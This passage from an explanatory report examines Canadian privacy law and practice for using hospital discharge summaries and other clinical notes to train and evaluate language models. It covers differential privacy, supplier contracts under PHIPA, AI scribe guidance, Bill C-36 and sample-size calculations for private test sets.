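An REB should also ask whether the guarantee covers each note or each patient. Patients in the family-practice experiment had about 14 notes each, so an ε of 4 per note could become as high as 56 per patient, which is almost no guarantee. Even a guarantee for each patient would not fully protect a man whose illness appears in his daughter's chart.

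The loss of accuracy varies widely. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared ways of training models with 1 billion parameters to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports tests of a smaller model on medical questions, and *PrivMedChat* (2026) covers a medical chatbot.

| Source | Task | Result with differential privacy |
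|---|---|---|
| Dufour and Duncan | Assigning codes to discharge summaries, with ε at 4 or 6 | The best method recovered up to 63% of ordinary performance, and membership inference did no better than chance |
| *What Hard Tokens Reveal* | Answering clinical knowledge questions | 21.5% correct, against 26.8% after ordinary adjustment and 57.4% before any adjustment |
| *PrivMedChat* | Answering patients' questions in conversation | A modest loss, which further training on feedback largely made up |

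In the second row, most of the performance loss came from adjusting the model on medical text, and differential privacy added a smaller amount. The first row is closest to the university team's project, and a model that keeps less than two-thirds of its performance may be no use to a pharmacist. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), a study of general language models, also found that the loss depends heavily on how the model is adjusted. A team that proposes differential privacy should therefore test it on its own task and show the REB the results.

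**Keeping the model inside the hospital** need not reduce accuracy. The hospital can decide who may prompt the model, record their prompts and withdraw the model if a problem appears. But insiders remain a risk. A billing clerk who cannot open a patient's chart could type the patient's appointment details into the model and read its response. Access to the model should therefore be at least as limited as access to the notes behind it. The main drawback is that researchers elsewhere cannot check or build on the model.

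The team could also run an existing model on the 5,000 test summaries first, and ask the hospital for the other 45,000 for training only if the results were not good enough. At Yale, the adjustment raised accuracy by about six percentage points. An REB with a similar estimate for the medication model could weigh the expected gain against the risk to the patients in the training set.

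## What changes when a company supplies the AI system?

The Ontario hospital in the earlier example wants to test an existing language model on 500 of its discharge summaries, but the model runs on a company's servers. Hospital staff send each summary over an encrypted connection, the model returns a list of medication changes, and a pharmacist checks the list. Nobody trains a model or publishes anything, but the company still handles patients' notes. The hospital's legal position depends on whether the company handles them only for the hospital or also for its own purposes.

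### Does the company act for the hospital?

A company that only runs the model and returns the answers acts on the hospital's behalf. Under PHIPA, passing notes between a custodian and its agent counts as use by the custodian, not as a disclosure. If the company supplies electronic services without being an agent, the regulation under PHIPA still forbids it to disclose the notes, or to use them except as necessary to provide the service.

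Many companies also have purposes of their own. The British Columbia privacy commissioner's guidance, *PIPA and AI scribes*, mentions quality assurance, new products, model training, marketing and sale to third parties. A hospital that lets a company use notes in these ways has disclosed them to a separate organisation and needs legal authority to do so, such as patients' consent or PHIPA's research procedure. The hospital still needs that authority if the contract calls the company a "service provider" but the company doesn't act as one.

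| | The company acts for the hospital | The company also acts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | It deletes summaries and answers when the hospital tells it to | It keeps them for as long as it finds them useful |
| Staff access | Staff open a summary only to fix a fault in the hospital's service | Staff read summaries to rate or improve the company's products |
| Training | Nothing the hospital sends enters a training set | Summaries, answers or the pharmacist's corrections help train a later model |

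If the company trains its model on patients' notes, the training benefits its other customers, and the model may memorise passages and reproduce them for strangers. Scassa writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Ontario custodians may not let third parties train AI systems on health-care recordings or transcripts without patients' express consent.

Retention is harder to classify. A company might store every prompt for a few weeks to detect misuse of its service. It could argue that it needs to do this to run the service safely, but that argument is weaker if its staff can browse the stored text or if the company alone decides how long to keep it. The hospital can avoid the dispute by buying a version of the service that stores nothing.

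Unlike the hospital, a university team that received the summaries under section 44 is not the custodian, so it cannot make the company the hospital's agent, and PHIPA limits when it may pass the summaries on. The research plan and the agreement with the hospital should therefore name the company and describe its service before the team uploads anything.

### What should the contract contain?

The hospital remains responsible for the notes while the company holds them. Most of the following terms correspond to questions that OIPC BC recommends clinics ask suppliers:

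- **Use:** The company may use the notes and the model's answers only to provide the service. The ban on other uses should cover copies that the company calls de-identified.
- **Retention:** The hospital sets the period, and the company confirms when it has deleted everything, including backups.
- **Access:** The contract limits which staff and subcontractors may open the notes, and the company records each time they do.
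- **Location:** The company states where it stores and processes the notes and asks before moving them.
- **Updates:** The company explains any change that affects the notes, and the hospital can refuse it.
- **Breaches and audits:** The company reports breaches promptly and shares the results of security assessments.
- **Ending:** The company returns or deletes the notes when the contract ends, and the same duty binds any buyer if the company is sold or goes bankrupt.

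A hospital cannot replace this work with a supplier's assurance that its product is compliant. According to OIPC BC, no accreditation program in Canada checks such claims, and compliance with American health-privacy law does not establish compliance with a provincial statute. PHIPA also applies in full during a free trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Minutti, 2026), a presentation from the Ontario commissioner's office. This matters for research because a small test on a trial account is an easy way to start a project.

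An Ontario hospital had no contract with Otter.ai when the company ended up with a transcript of clinical rounds captured by an AI transcription tool. The law firm DWW reports that the hospital told a former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the transcript. The commissioner recommended that the hospital also send its own formal request, and that its breach protocol require staff to contact outside companies immediately. A contract would have given the hospital a right to deletion, but without one it could only ask.

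### What do regulators expect of AI scribes?

An AI scribe records a consultation and turns it into a note. On 28 January 2026, the Ontario and British Columbia commissioners each released guidance on these tools. The law firm Aird & Berlis describes the guidance as non-binding. The table draws on Minutti, OIPC BC and a comparison by the law firm BLG, *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026).

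| | Ontario | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Custodians, including hospitals and clinics | Private clinics and practices, but not most hospitals |
| Patients' consent | Generally needed | Express consent needed in most clinical situations |
| Training by the supplier | Needs valid consent or a very low risk of re-identification, which recordings almost never meet | Needs authority under the private-sector privacy Act, and voice data usually remain personal information |
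| Recordings | Best practice is to delete them once a clinician has validated the summary | Delete them after transcription unless there is a clear and reasonable purpose for keeping them |
| Checking the supplier | Custodians may consider others' assessments but must do their own due diligence | Ask for error rates from realistic clinical settings, preferably measured by a third party |

Ontario's position on consent is unusual, because custodians do not normally ask patients before adopting new software. Minutti explains that no provision explicitly permits an AI scribe to collect, use or disclose health information without consent. A scribe also captures far more than a doctor would write down, including relatives' voices and remarks unrelated to the visit.

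Alberta is stricter about training AI models. BLG reports that suppliers there may not train models on personal health information, even with patients' consent. The province's medical regulator, CPSA, has published a reminder from Alberta's privacy commissioner that an AI scribe company is probably the custodian's "information manager", which leaves the custodian accountable for what the company does.

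The Ontario guidance creates no duties for the private sector, as Baker McKenzie (2026) points out. It will affect suppliers mainly through their customers, since a hospital that wants to meet the commissioner's expectations has to write those expectations into its contracts. A large hospital can probably negotiate such terms, but a family doctor who accepts a standard agreement has little chance of changing it.

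### Which expectations carry over to research?

The expectations for companies that supply AI systems to clinics apply almost unchanged in research. A company that stores discharge summaries for a research team poses the same risks as one that stores them for a clinic, so the limits on use, retention and access should be the same. The British Columbia commissioner's wariness of the word "de-identified" should also carry over, since the province's private-sector Act has no such category. Under that Act, information is either personal information or not, and much of what suppliers call de-identified is still personal information.

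Control over updates matters even more in research. The commissioner worries about "function creep", in which a transcription tool later begins to suggest diagnoses. Updates can also undermine a research team's results, because if the company replaces the model after the first 250 summaries, the two halves of the test measure different systems. The contract should fix the model version for the length of the study, or at least require notice of any change.

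The consent rule for AI scribes does not apply in the same way to the 500 existing summaries. A scribe collects new information from a patient who is present and can be asked for consent. PHIPA lets an REB approve research on these summaries without consent. In its summary of Ontario law, BLG states that secondary use needs consent or de-identification, but it is describing the supplier's own uses of scribe data and leaves out this research route. The company still could not train its commercial model on the summaries unless the research plan included that use and the REB had approved it.

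Human review also serves different purposes in clinical care and in the medication test. A clinician must correct an AI scribe's note before it guides anyone's care. In the test, the pharmacist's corrections are the study's results, and no patient's treatment depends on them. Overwriting the model's lists with the corrected versions would destroy the data.

Researchers should take particular care with notes that an AI scribe helped to write, because the hospital may have promised patients that it would use the recordings only to prepare the note. A later study of the recordings would then break that promise, and an REB should treat the promise as a limit on what patients agreed to.

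### What if the company processes notes outside Canada?

No single Canadian law keeps health records in the country. The rules depend on the province and on who holds the notes.

| Law | Effect on processing abroad |
|---|---|
| Ontario's PHIPA | No general ban, but the hospital must still protect the notes |
| Quebec's health-information Act | A privacy impact assessment must show adequate protection before the notes leave Quebec |
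| Alberta's Health Information Act | Notes leaving Alberta for research need a written agreement that keeps them under the custodian's control |
| British Columbia's private-sector Act | No specific rule, but the clinic must satisfy its duty to secure the information |

An assessment of foreign processing should cover what the notes contain, which countries and subcontractors will handle them, how the law there protects them, and what the hospital can do if something goes wrong. OIPC BC recommends such an assessment for private clinics, although their Act does not require one. OIPC BC also says a clinic is unlikely to meet its security duty if the supplier processes patients' information in a country without the rule of law or with inadequate privacy laws. In Ontario, Minutti says custodians who use scribes should be able to explain, among other things, any processing or storage outside Canada.

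A foreign court or police force may also be able to order the company to hand over notes. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can use legal process to obtain data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the provider stores them. Keeping notes in an American company's Toronto data centre therefore doesn't reduce this risk, although it does reduce some others.

A contract cannot override a foreign court order, but it can require the company to notify the hospital when the law allows, challenge orders that are too broad and hand over no more than it must. Encryption offers limited protection because a hosted model ordinarily needs the text in readable form, and the company often holds the keys to the data it stores. Short retention is the best protection, since the company cannot hand over summaries it has already deleted.

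The chance of such an order is probably small for most patients, but the harm could be severe for a few, such as someone with an immigration case in the other country. A hospital could exclude the most sensitive notes from the test or run a model on its own computers.

### Can a company build its own product from the notes?

In Ontario, a company that wants notes for its own product can lawfully request them by obtaining patients' consent or by applying to the hospital as a researcher under section 44. The section 44 procedure limits the fees the hospital can charge, so the hospital cannot sell identifiable notes at a profit.

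The fee limit does not apply to de-identified information, which falls outside the Act's definition of personal health information. The custodian in PHIPA Decision 175 sold such information. A hospital therefore has a financial reason to declare that its notes no longer identify anyone, which is very hard to establish for free text. An independent check of the de-identification would be worth requiring whenever payment is involved.

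The law does not require the hospital to share in the product's profits or to tell patients who bought the data. But public support drops when a company stands to gain, so patients may object to a contract that meets only the minimum legal conditions.

### What would Bill C-36 change?

PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law, matters here mainly for the AI company and for private businesses that hold notes, such as virtual-care services.

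The federal government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. This is the third attempt to replace them, after bills from 2020 and 2022 died in Parliament. The law firm Osler summarises the bill in *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026).

The bill would settle the status of suppliers much as described above. A company could transfer personal information to a service provider without consent if it ensured "equivalent" protection, a higher standard than PIPEDA's "comparable" protection. The provider would have only two direct duties, to safeguard the information and to report breaches to its customer. If it used the information for any purpose other than the one it was transferred for, the whole Act would apply to it.

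#### De-identified data

Under the bill, de-identified information no longer identifies a person directly, but it still carries some risk of identification and remains personal information. PHIPA takes nearly the opposite approach, so a company's promise to "de-identify" discharge summaries could mean less than an Ontario hospital's.

People would lose some rights over de-identified data, including the rights to access, correction and deletion. Organisations could not use the data to identify anyone, except for purposes such as testing the fairness and accuracy of models built from it. Knowingly breaking that ban could bring a fine of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is higher, far above PHIPA's maximum.

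Anonymized information would fall outside the Act. The 2022 bill set a standard that Henderson thought organisations could rarely meet. The new definition keeps the words "by any means", but the test is whether there is a "reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identification. Tables can meet that test, but notes that contain unusual stories present the same difficulty as they do under PHIPA's test.

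#### Research and business uses

The 2022 bill would have let organisations disclose personal information without consent for "statistics, study or research purposes" and for "socially beneficial purposes". Bill C-36 contains neither exception. PIPEDA's research exception would disappear with the rest of its privacy rules unless Parliament added a replacement.

At the same time, the bill expands the exceptions for businesses, which could handle personal information without consent for defined business activities and for legitimate interests, subject to strict conditions. The legitimate-interests exception would cover disclosure as well as collection and use. A virtual-care company that wanted to share its notes with a university could no longer rely on an exception written for research, yet it might argue that sharing them with a commercial partner served its legitimate interests. The company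 would still have to show that a reasonable person would consider the purpose appropriate, and the bill lists health information among the types that may be sensitive.

#### Enforcement and status

The federal Privacy Commissioner now investigates companies and makes recommendations that do not bind them. The bill would give these powers to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission:

- penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, so that the percentage applies once revenue passes about $333 million;
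- binding orders, which companies could appeal to the Federal Court;
- approval of certification programs, whose members would escape these penalties if they were in compliance at the time.

People harmed by a violation could also sue after a final finding, a compliance agreement or a conviction.

The cabinet would appoint the commission's three to five members, and one of them would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government. The campaign group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting investment in AI. Osler's analysis supports the factual part of the objection, since the new commissioner would not be an agent of Parliament. The Privacy Commissioner's office, which led the OpenAI investigation, would lose its private-sector cases, though it never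 had the power to fine a company.

Bill C-36 was at second reading in the House of Commons over the summer, with no debate yet recorded at that stage (Parliament of Canada, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026). It was still a proposal in November. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that it is not expected to take effect until about 2030, so PIPEDA will govern AI suppliers for some years even if the bill passes.

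#### The health researchers' objection

Horizon Weekly's *Health researchers warn proposed federal privacy law could expose sensitive medical data* (9 November 2026) reported that Canadian health researchers see significant gaps in the bill and fear these could leave medical information open to commercial exploitation as AI spreads through health care.

According to Digital Watch's *Canada seeks stronger privacy rights through new digital governance law*, the government argues for the bill on the grounds that the existing law, PIPEDA, is more than 25 years old and does not reflect AI or automated decisions. That is a good reason to replace PIPEDA, but it does not answer a complaint about what the replacement leaves out. Supporters have a stronger argument in the bill's provisions, under which companies would face large penalties for using information inappropriately and de-identified health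 data would stay under the Act.

The researchers' concern is strongest for notes that private companies already hold, because the business exceptions would apply to them directly. It is weaker for hospital notes, since the bill would not give companies a new right to obtain them. Provincial law would still determine whether the hospital could release its summaries, and the contract would still determine what the company could do with them while working for the hospital.

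## How can a private set of notes be used to evaluate an AI system?

A hospital choosing between two AI products can test both on a private dataset, a set of unpublished notes that stays under a custodian's control. Researchers also use these datasets to find out how well models handle real Canadian records.

### Why public notes are not enough

MIMIC-IV, the best-known public collection of clinical notes, comes from a single hospital in Boston. It includes 330,485 de-identified discharge summaries for 145,915 patients. Researchers can download them from an online repository, and some use them to train models. *The word and the way*, a paper on German medical language models, describes the summaries as well suited to training.

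MIMIC-IV is a doubtful test because a model trained on one of its summaries may answer questions about it partly from memory. Evaluators call this **contamination**. According to Island Health, its ethics boards assess medical devices that use machine learning against principles from Health Canada and its American and British counterparts. One of these principles is that training sets should be independent of test sets.

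Contamination may be less common than evaluators fear. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from 59 sets of clinical text in nine languages, and found that most of the tasks did not appear to have been in the models' training data. This weakens the case for private notes somewhat. But some tasks remain in doubt, and BRIDGE is public, so developers may train later models on it.

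Public notes also differ from Canadian ones. Canadian laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre, while American ones use milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 10 is somewhat high in Canadian units but life-threateningly low in American units. A model trained mainly on American notes might misread a Canadian result, and testing it on Boston summaries would not reveal the mistake. French notes are even scarcer. Only three of BRIDGE's 87 tasks are in French.

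Private notes can still overlap with a model's training data, which could make the test less reliable. If a hospital has sent summaries to a supplier that trains on its customers' data, the supplier's next model may have been trained on them. The hospital should check this before it draws a sample.

### Four ways to run the test

The table compares four arrangements for an Ontario hospital whose test counts as research rather than quality improvement.

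| Arrangement | Who sees the notes | Approvals | What the team can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model inside the hospital | Hospital staff on the study | Research plan and REB approval | Scores, prompts, code and the exact model |
| Use a hosted model under contract | The same staff and the company's computers, plus company staff if the contract allows it | The same, and a contract with the company | Scores, prompts, code and the model's version name |
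| Let outsiders submit a model and return only scores | Hospital staff | The same, and terms with the developer on what leaves the hospital | Scores, and the model if its developer agrees |
| Use synthetic notes | Anyone, if the notes reveal nothing about a real patient | REB approval for any step that uses real notes | Everything, including the notes |

If outside researchers receive real notes under any of these arrangements, PHIPA's section 44 applies and they also need a research agreement.

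#### Running the model inside the hospital

Running the model inside the hospital exposes the notes to the fewest people. In *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*, researchers ran a language model on a computer inside a Japanese hospital and did not redact the notes first. Only study authors with authorised access on site could read the text, and the results used for analysis were numbers. The hospital told patients about the study on its website and let them opt out. An Ontario REB could not treat silence after a website notice as consent, so a hospital there would still need a waiver.

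The main limit is hardware, because a hospital may not have a computer that can run the largest open models. Smaller models can still be useful. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested open models of 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. The best model made clinically significant errors in 2.9% of its answers.

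#### Using a hosted model under contract

A hosted model lets a hospital use systems it could not run itself, and the contract determines who else can read the notes. A Dutch university hospital used OpenAI's GPT-4o through its record system to write discharge summaries and compare them with doctors' own. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the hospital had switched off outside parties' human review of inputs and outputs, and its ethics board waived the requirement for patient consent.

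The hospital's security staff may also limit how many notes researchers can use. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* reports that the University of Michigan's information assurance team allowed researchers to use language models on no more than 3,000 notes because the notes contained sensitive information. The researchers drew 2,999 notes for their study.

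Island Health recommended in 2024 that researchers who plan to analyse data with ChatGPT ask OpenAI to exclude the data from training and give the company's reply to the research ethics board. Excluding the notes also keeps them usable for evaluation, since notes in a company's training set can no longer be used to test its next model fairly.

#### Letting outsiders submit a model

A developer can send its model to the hospital, where staff run it on the notes and send back the scores, so the developer never reads the notes. The hospital should calculate the scores itself and run the model without an internet connection, because malicious software could transmit the text. Companies keep the parameters of their best commercial models secret, so this arrangement suits open models and small specialised ones.

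If a developer submits many versions of a model, one can score well by chance. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions that each have a true error rate of 2%, and the versions make their mistakes independently of one another. On a test of 200 notes, the chance that at least one version makes no errors is nearly 60%. The developer could then advertise a perfect score. The hospital should limit the number of attempts and keep some notes in reserve for a final check.

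A Canadian project came close to this arrangement. In *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model developed at British Columbia's cancer registry and tested it on pathology reports in Newfoundland and Labrador. The reports stayed in their province and only the model's parameters moved between provinces, much as in VITAL's design. But the model had already learned from about 1.1 million British Columbia reports, so its parameters could contain traces of them. This risk is probably lower than for a model that writes notes, because this one only sorts reports into categories.

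#### Using synthetic notes

Synthetic notes are text that a person or a model invents to resemble real notes. A team can publish them if they reveal nothing about a real patient, but making them from real notes is itself a use of those notes. In *Clinical Assessment of Fine-Tuned Open-Source LLMs in Cardiology*, Korean researchers sent only a subset of their de-identified data to outside services to produce synthetic data, and did their main evaluation on local models. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) concerns rephrasing at a scale of a million notes. Rephrasing alone does not make a note anonymous, because it keeps the patient's story.

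Synthetic notes also make a weaker test, since they may leave out the contradictions, pasted text and private abbreviations that make real notes hard. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in southwestern Ontario, that built a model to turn therapists' point-form scratch notes into formal progress notes. Therapists rarely keep their scratch notes, so the team had another language model write synthetic ones to match old progress notes, using 45 real pairs as examples. Three therapists rated the synthetic notes for realism and accuracy over three rounds.

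The team then gave the finished model to ten therapists for three weeks. The model saved time only when the researchers coached therapists to write very brief scratch notes, and the therapists tended to go back to detailed notes afterwards. A test on synthetic scratch notes could not have shown how therapists would choose to write.

### Canadian tests on real notes

Few Canadian teams have published tests of language models on real notes. Besides the KidsAbility and cancer registry projects, there is a Calgary study, *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It tested how well several open models found patients' other illnesses in hospital notes by comparing their answers with an earlier chart review done by people.

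| | Calgary hospital | KidsAbility, Ontario | Newfoundland and Labrador cancer registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Martin and colleagues | DiMaio and colleagues | Simkin and colleagues |
| Notes | Notes of 10,659 adult inpatients | 27,462 older progress notes and 973 newer ones, after filtering | About 104,000 pathology reports for one task and 22,000 for another |
| REB approval and consent | The abstract mentions neither | REB approved the use without further consent | The methods section mentions neither |
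| Where the model ran | A secure computing environment | Training data on KidsAbility's authorised servers, through Amazon Web Services | Inside the province, with training on one desktop computer |
| Main result | Recall of 96% and precision of 70% for the largest model | Better notes than therapists wrote by hand, but no significant time saving | Two models together missed 24 cancers in the main test |
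| What the team shared | Summary results | Summary results and the training method | Summary results, and model parameters between provinces |

A single score can mislead, as the Calgary results show. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, found 97% of the illnesses recorded in the chart review (its recall), slightly more than the largest model did. But only 40% of the illnesses it reported were in the review, so a hospital that looked at recall alone would have picked a model whose diagnoses were mostly wrong. Results also varied considerably from one illness to another.

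KidsAbility's approvals are the closest match to the Ontario rules described earlier. Families had given general consent to research use when they signed the centre's privacy policy, and the team left out children whose parents had opted out of research. KidsAbility staff removed names, ages, locations and other linked details before the researchers saw anything, and software then replaced names and ages that remained in the text. The team still sought REB review because some identifying details might have remained. Part of the redaction used an Amazon service, so a company's system processed the notes before they were fully redacted.

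In Newfoundland and Labrador, the main test set had 20,777 reports, about a fifth of which showed cancer. The two models missed 48 and 54 cancers when used separately. Flagging every report that either model flagged cut the misses to 24, or roughly 0.6% of the cancers, but it also raised more false alarms, and about 12 in every 100 flagged reports showed no cancer. A registry can accept that if its staff check each flagged report. The team also tested the models on newer reports from 2024, but in the second task all of them were reportable to the registry, so the team could not use them to measure how often the models wrongly flag a report.

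Cancer registries are well placed to evaluate AI systems on clinical text because they already hold it. British Columbia's registry has received all of the province's pathology reports in real time since 2020 (*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, 2024). It has also used language models to sort reports by tumour group (*ELM*, 2025). Pathology reports follow more regular formats than progress notes, so results on them may not apply to notes from a hospital ward.

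### A worked case: 2,000 Ontario discharge summaries

Suppose the Ontario hospital from the earlier examples wants to know whether a company's hosted model or an open model on the hospital's own server lists medication changes more accurately. Published comparisons do not settle this. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), commercial models did best overall, though an open model came close after further training. Wu and colleagues found that open models can match commercial ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both comparisons.

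The hospital wants other hospitals to rely on the results, so the test is research and needs approval from a research ethics board (REB). The plan submitted to the REB names the company that runs the hosted model.

Consent is the harder issue. Asking 2,000 patients, at ten minutes each, would take about 333 hours. Marking the 2,000 summaries by hand would take about 286 hours, based on an English project in which clinicians spent an average of 8 minutes 35 seconds on each of 1,876 discharge summaries (*Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*). An REB could fairly ask why the hospital has time for one task and not the other, so the hospital should base its request for a waiver on the patients it cannot trace and the risk of bias, not on the time needed to ask for consent.

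Staff draw 2,000 summaries at random from the past year, taking no more than one per patient and excluding patients who have refused research use. They run software to remove names as a safeguard, but still treat the summaries as personal health information.

The team writes its instructions to the models (the prompts) using synthetic summaries, so mistakes don't expose any patient's information. It then tries the prompts on a few dozen real summaries that the research plan covers but that aren't among the 2,000 used for the test. If staff adjusted the prompts after seeing the test results, the scores would overstate how well the models perform.

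Each model should get its own prompt wording. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, a study at two American sites, found that the best instructions varied considerably from model to model, so a single prompt could favour one by accident. In BRIDGE, 91 of the 95 models did better when the prompt included five worked examples. The hospital can use synthetic examples, because examples from real notes would be sent to the company again with every request.

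A pharmacist reads each summary and lists the medication changes before seeing either model's answer, because the answers might influence the list. A model's answer counts as wrong if it omits a change, invents one, or gives the wrong drug or dose. The pharmacist also notes which errors could have harmed a patient, because missing that a blood thinner was stopped matters more than missing a change of vitamin tablets.

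A second pharmacist independently marks 200 of the summaries. If the two pharmacists disagree on 3% of them, a one-percentage-point gap between the models may be due as much to the pharmacists' judgement as to the models.

The open model runs on a server with no internet connection, and the hosted model runs under a contract with the limits described earlier on retention, training, staff access and updates.

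**Comparing the results.** Suppose the hosted model is wrong on 40 summaries (2%) and the local one on 60 (3%).

| | Hosted model right | Hosted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Local model right** | 1,915 | 25 |
| **Local model wrong** | 45 | 15 |

Both models were right, or both wrong, on 1,930 summaries, which reveal nothing about which is better. The comparison depends on the other 70. If *b* is the number that only the hosted model got wrong, *c* the number that only the local model got wrong and *n* the size of the test, the margin of error for the difference is:

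1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

With 25, 45 and 2,000, the margin is about 0.8 percentage points. The hosted model is better by 1 point, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.8 points. With 200 summaries and the same proportions, the margin would be about 2.6 points, and the hospital could not tell which model was better.

The hosted model would produce about ten fewer faulty lists per thousand, but a company would process every patient's summary. If a pharmacist checks each list anyway, the hospital could reasonably choose the less accurate model to keep the notes in-house.

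The hospital can publish the error rates and their margins of error, the prompts, the model versions, the marking rules, the code and the synthetic summaries. It cannot publish any quotation or small-group result that could identify a patient. It keeps the marked set for the period stated in its plan.

### How many notes does the test need?

Each summary that the hospital leaves out is one fewer patient whose record strangers read or a company processes. But a smaller test gives a vaguer answer. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* summaries, the usual 95% margin of error is:

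1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The table assumes an error rate of 2%, which is in the same region as the Finnish result, and uses the English marking time.

| Summaries | Expected errors | Margin of error | Hours of marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | ±1.9 points | 29 |
| 500 | 10 | ±1.2 points | 72 |
| 2,000 | 40 | ±0.6 points | 286 |
| 8,000 | 160 | ±0.3 points | 1,144 |

The hospital has to read four times as many summaries to halve the margin of error. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 summaries narrows the estimate from roughly 0% to 4% to between 1.4% and 2.6%, which could change a decision. Increasing it again to 8,000 mostly adds precision that isn't needed to choose a tool, and it exposes the notes of 6,000 more patients. A research ethics board (REB) would have good reason to refuse the second increase.

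The formula is unreliable when there are very few errors. For 4 errors in 200, the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rare events, gives a range of about 0.8% to 5%. The results of a small test can therefore seem more reassuring than they should.

A small test can be enough to reject a bad model. If the first 200 summaries contain 20 errors, the true rate is very unlikely to be near 2%, and the hospital can stop without opening the other 1,800. The plan should set this stopping rule in advance. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 models on only 380 notes from two American institutions. With that many notes, an error rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Each note was labeled for 29 conditions, so there were far more individual answers to score.

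The hospital needs a larger sample to evaluate the system on smaller groups of patients. If 5% of the patients in a sample of 2,000 have kidney failure, the hospital has 100 summaries for that group and a margin of error of about 2.7 points. A sample of 200 would include only 10 such summaries, too few for a useful estimate. The hospital could draw more summaries from patients with kidney failure, which might be fairer to them as a group but would expose more of their records.

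Another way to collect less data is to take less from each patient. The English researchers examined three short fields from each discharge summary, one of which was "Medication Changes". If the hospital only wants to know whether a model can tidy up that field, it doesn't need to send the patient's social history, but it does need to send the whole summary to test whether the model finds medication changes that doctors mentioned elsewhere.

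A smaller sample also weakens the case for waiving consent, so the hospital might have to ask patients for consent and accept any bias that results when some refuse or don't answer its letters.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone can download a public dataset and repeat a study that used it. With private notes, readers have to trust that the hospital drew a fair sample, marked it correctly and reported every result. If the pharmacist marking the notes misunderstood a common abbreviation, nobody outside the hospital could discover the error. Publishing the notes would let others check the work, but it would also expose patients' private information and let developers train their systems on the test material.

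If a hospital publishes everything except the notes, outsiders can use the code and synthetic summaries to check that the scoring works as the hospital describes, but they cannot check the marking without the notes.

Controlled access can fill some of that gap. *Medical Respite Care and Changes in Acute Care Use*, a study of homeless people in Edmonton that did not involve AI, used records that the provincial health authority cannot make public but may share with people who meet set criteria. Ontario's regulation similarly allows a researcher to share information with someone who needs it to verify the research. An independent pharmacist could come to the hospital, mark 200 summaries chosen at random and report how often their marks agreed with the original ones. The research plan would have to allow the marked set to be kept long enough for this check, which conflicts with the wish to destroy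 notes early.

A second hospital can repeat the test on its own notes without either hospital seeing the other's records. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* describes how the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins did this when they used GPT-4 Turbo to identify patients who had recently lived in long-term care. Each ran the same prompt inside its own secure cloud, but they used different versions of the model, so a difference in their results could come from the notes or from the version.

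Even the hospital may be unable to repeat its own test once a company withdraws a hosted model. It can store a copy of an open model, though, and run it again ten years later. This is a good reason to include an open model in any comparison, even if the hospital expects the hosted one to perform better.

If the hospital publicly registered its plan before the test, readers could see whether it later changed its measure of success. The Dutch hospital registered its protocol, but in an internal registry that outsiders cannot consult. Public registration would not reduce patients' privacy, because a protocol contains none of their notes.

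### What evidence does a public body want?

Canada's Drug Agency assesses drugs and other health technologies and advises on whether public plans should pay for them. The companies that submit evidence increasingly use data from routine care, some of it recorded as free text. In July 2026 the agency published guidance on using AI to turn that text into structured data. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the agency's position is that using AI needs a clear justification and that AI should not yet replace well-established approaches that can produce reliable results.

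*Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*, by McCool, reports that human abstraction, in which people read the records and fill in a form, should remain the primary approach where it can produce robust results. AI may supplement it. The agency adopts its British counterpart's principle of "augmentation, not replacement, of human involvement", and wants people to oversee the work throughout, not just give a "cursory sign off" at the end.

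The time needed to mark summaries by hand shows when using AI could be justified under this guidance. One person could read 2,000 summaries in a few weeks, so the agency would probably expect people to do it. The English project also had 107,000 unmarked summaries, which at the same pace would take one person more than 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A company could justify using a model for those, with a few thousand marked summaries as proof that the model works.

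The agency expects a submission to report:

- the model, its version and settings, the prompts and any fine-tuning;
- how the team prepared the text, and how it settled disagreements;
- the training and test data, and the annotators' expertise;
- performance on suitable measures, including for relevant groups of patients;
- differences between the test data and the data in the actual study;
- how extraction errors could affect the study's conclusions.

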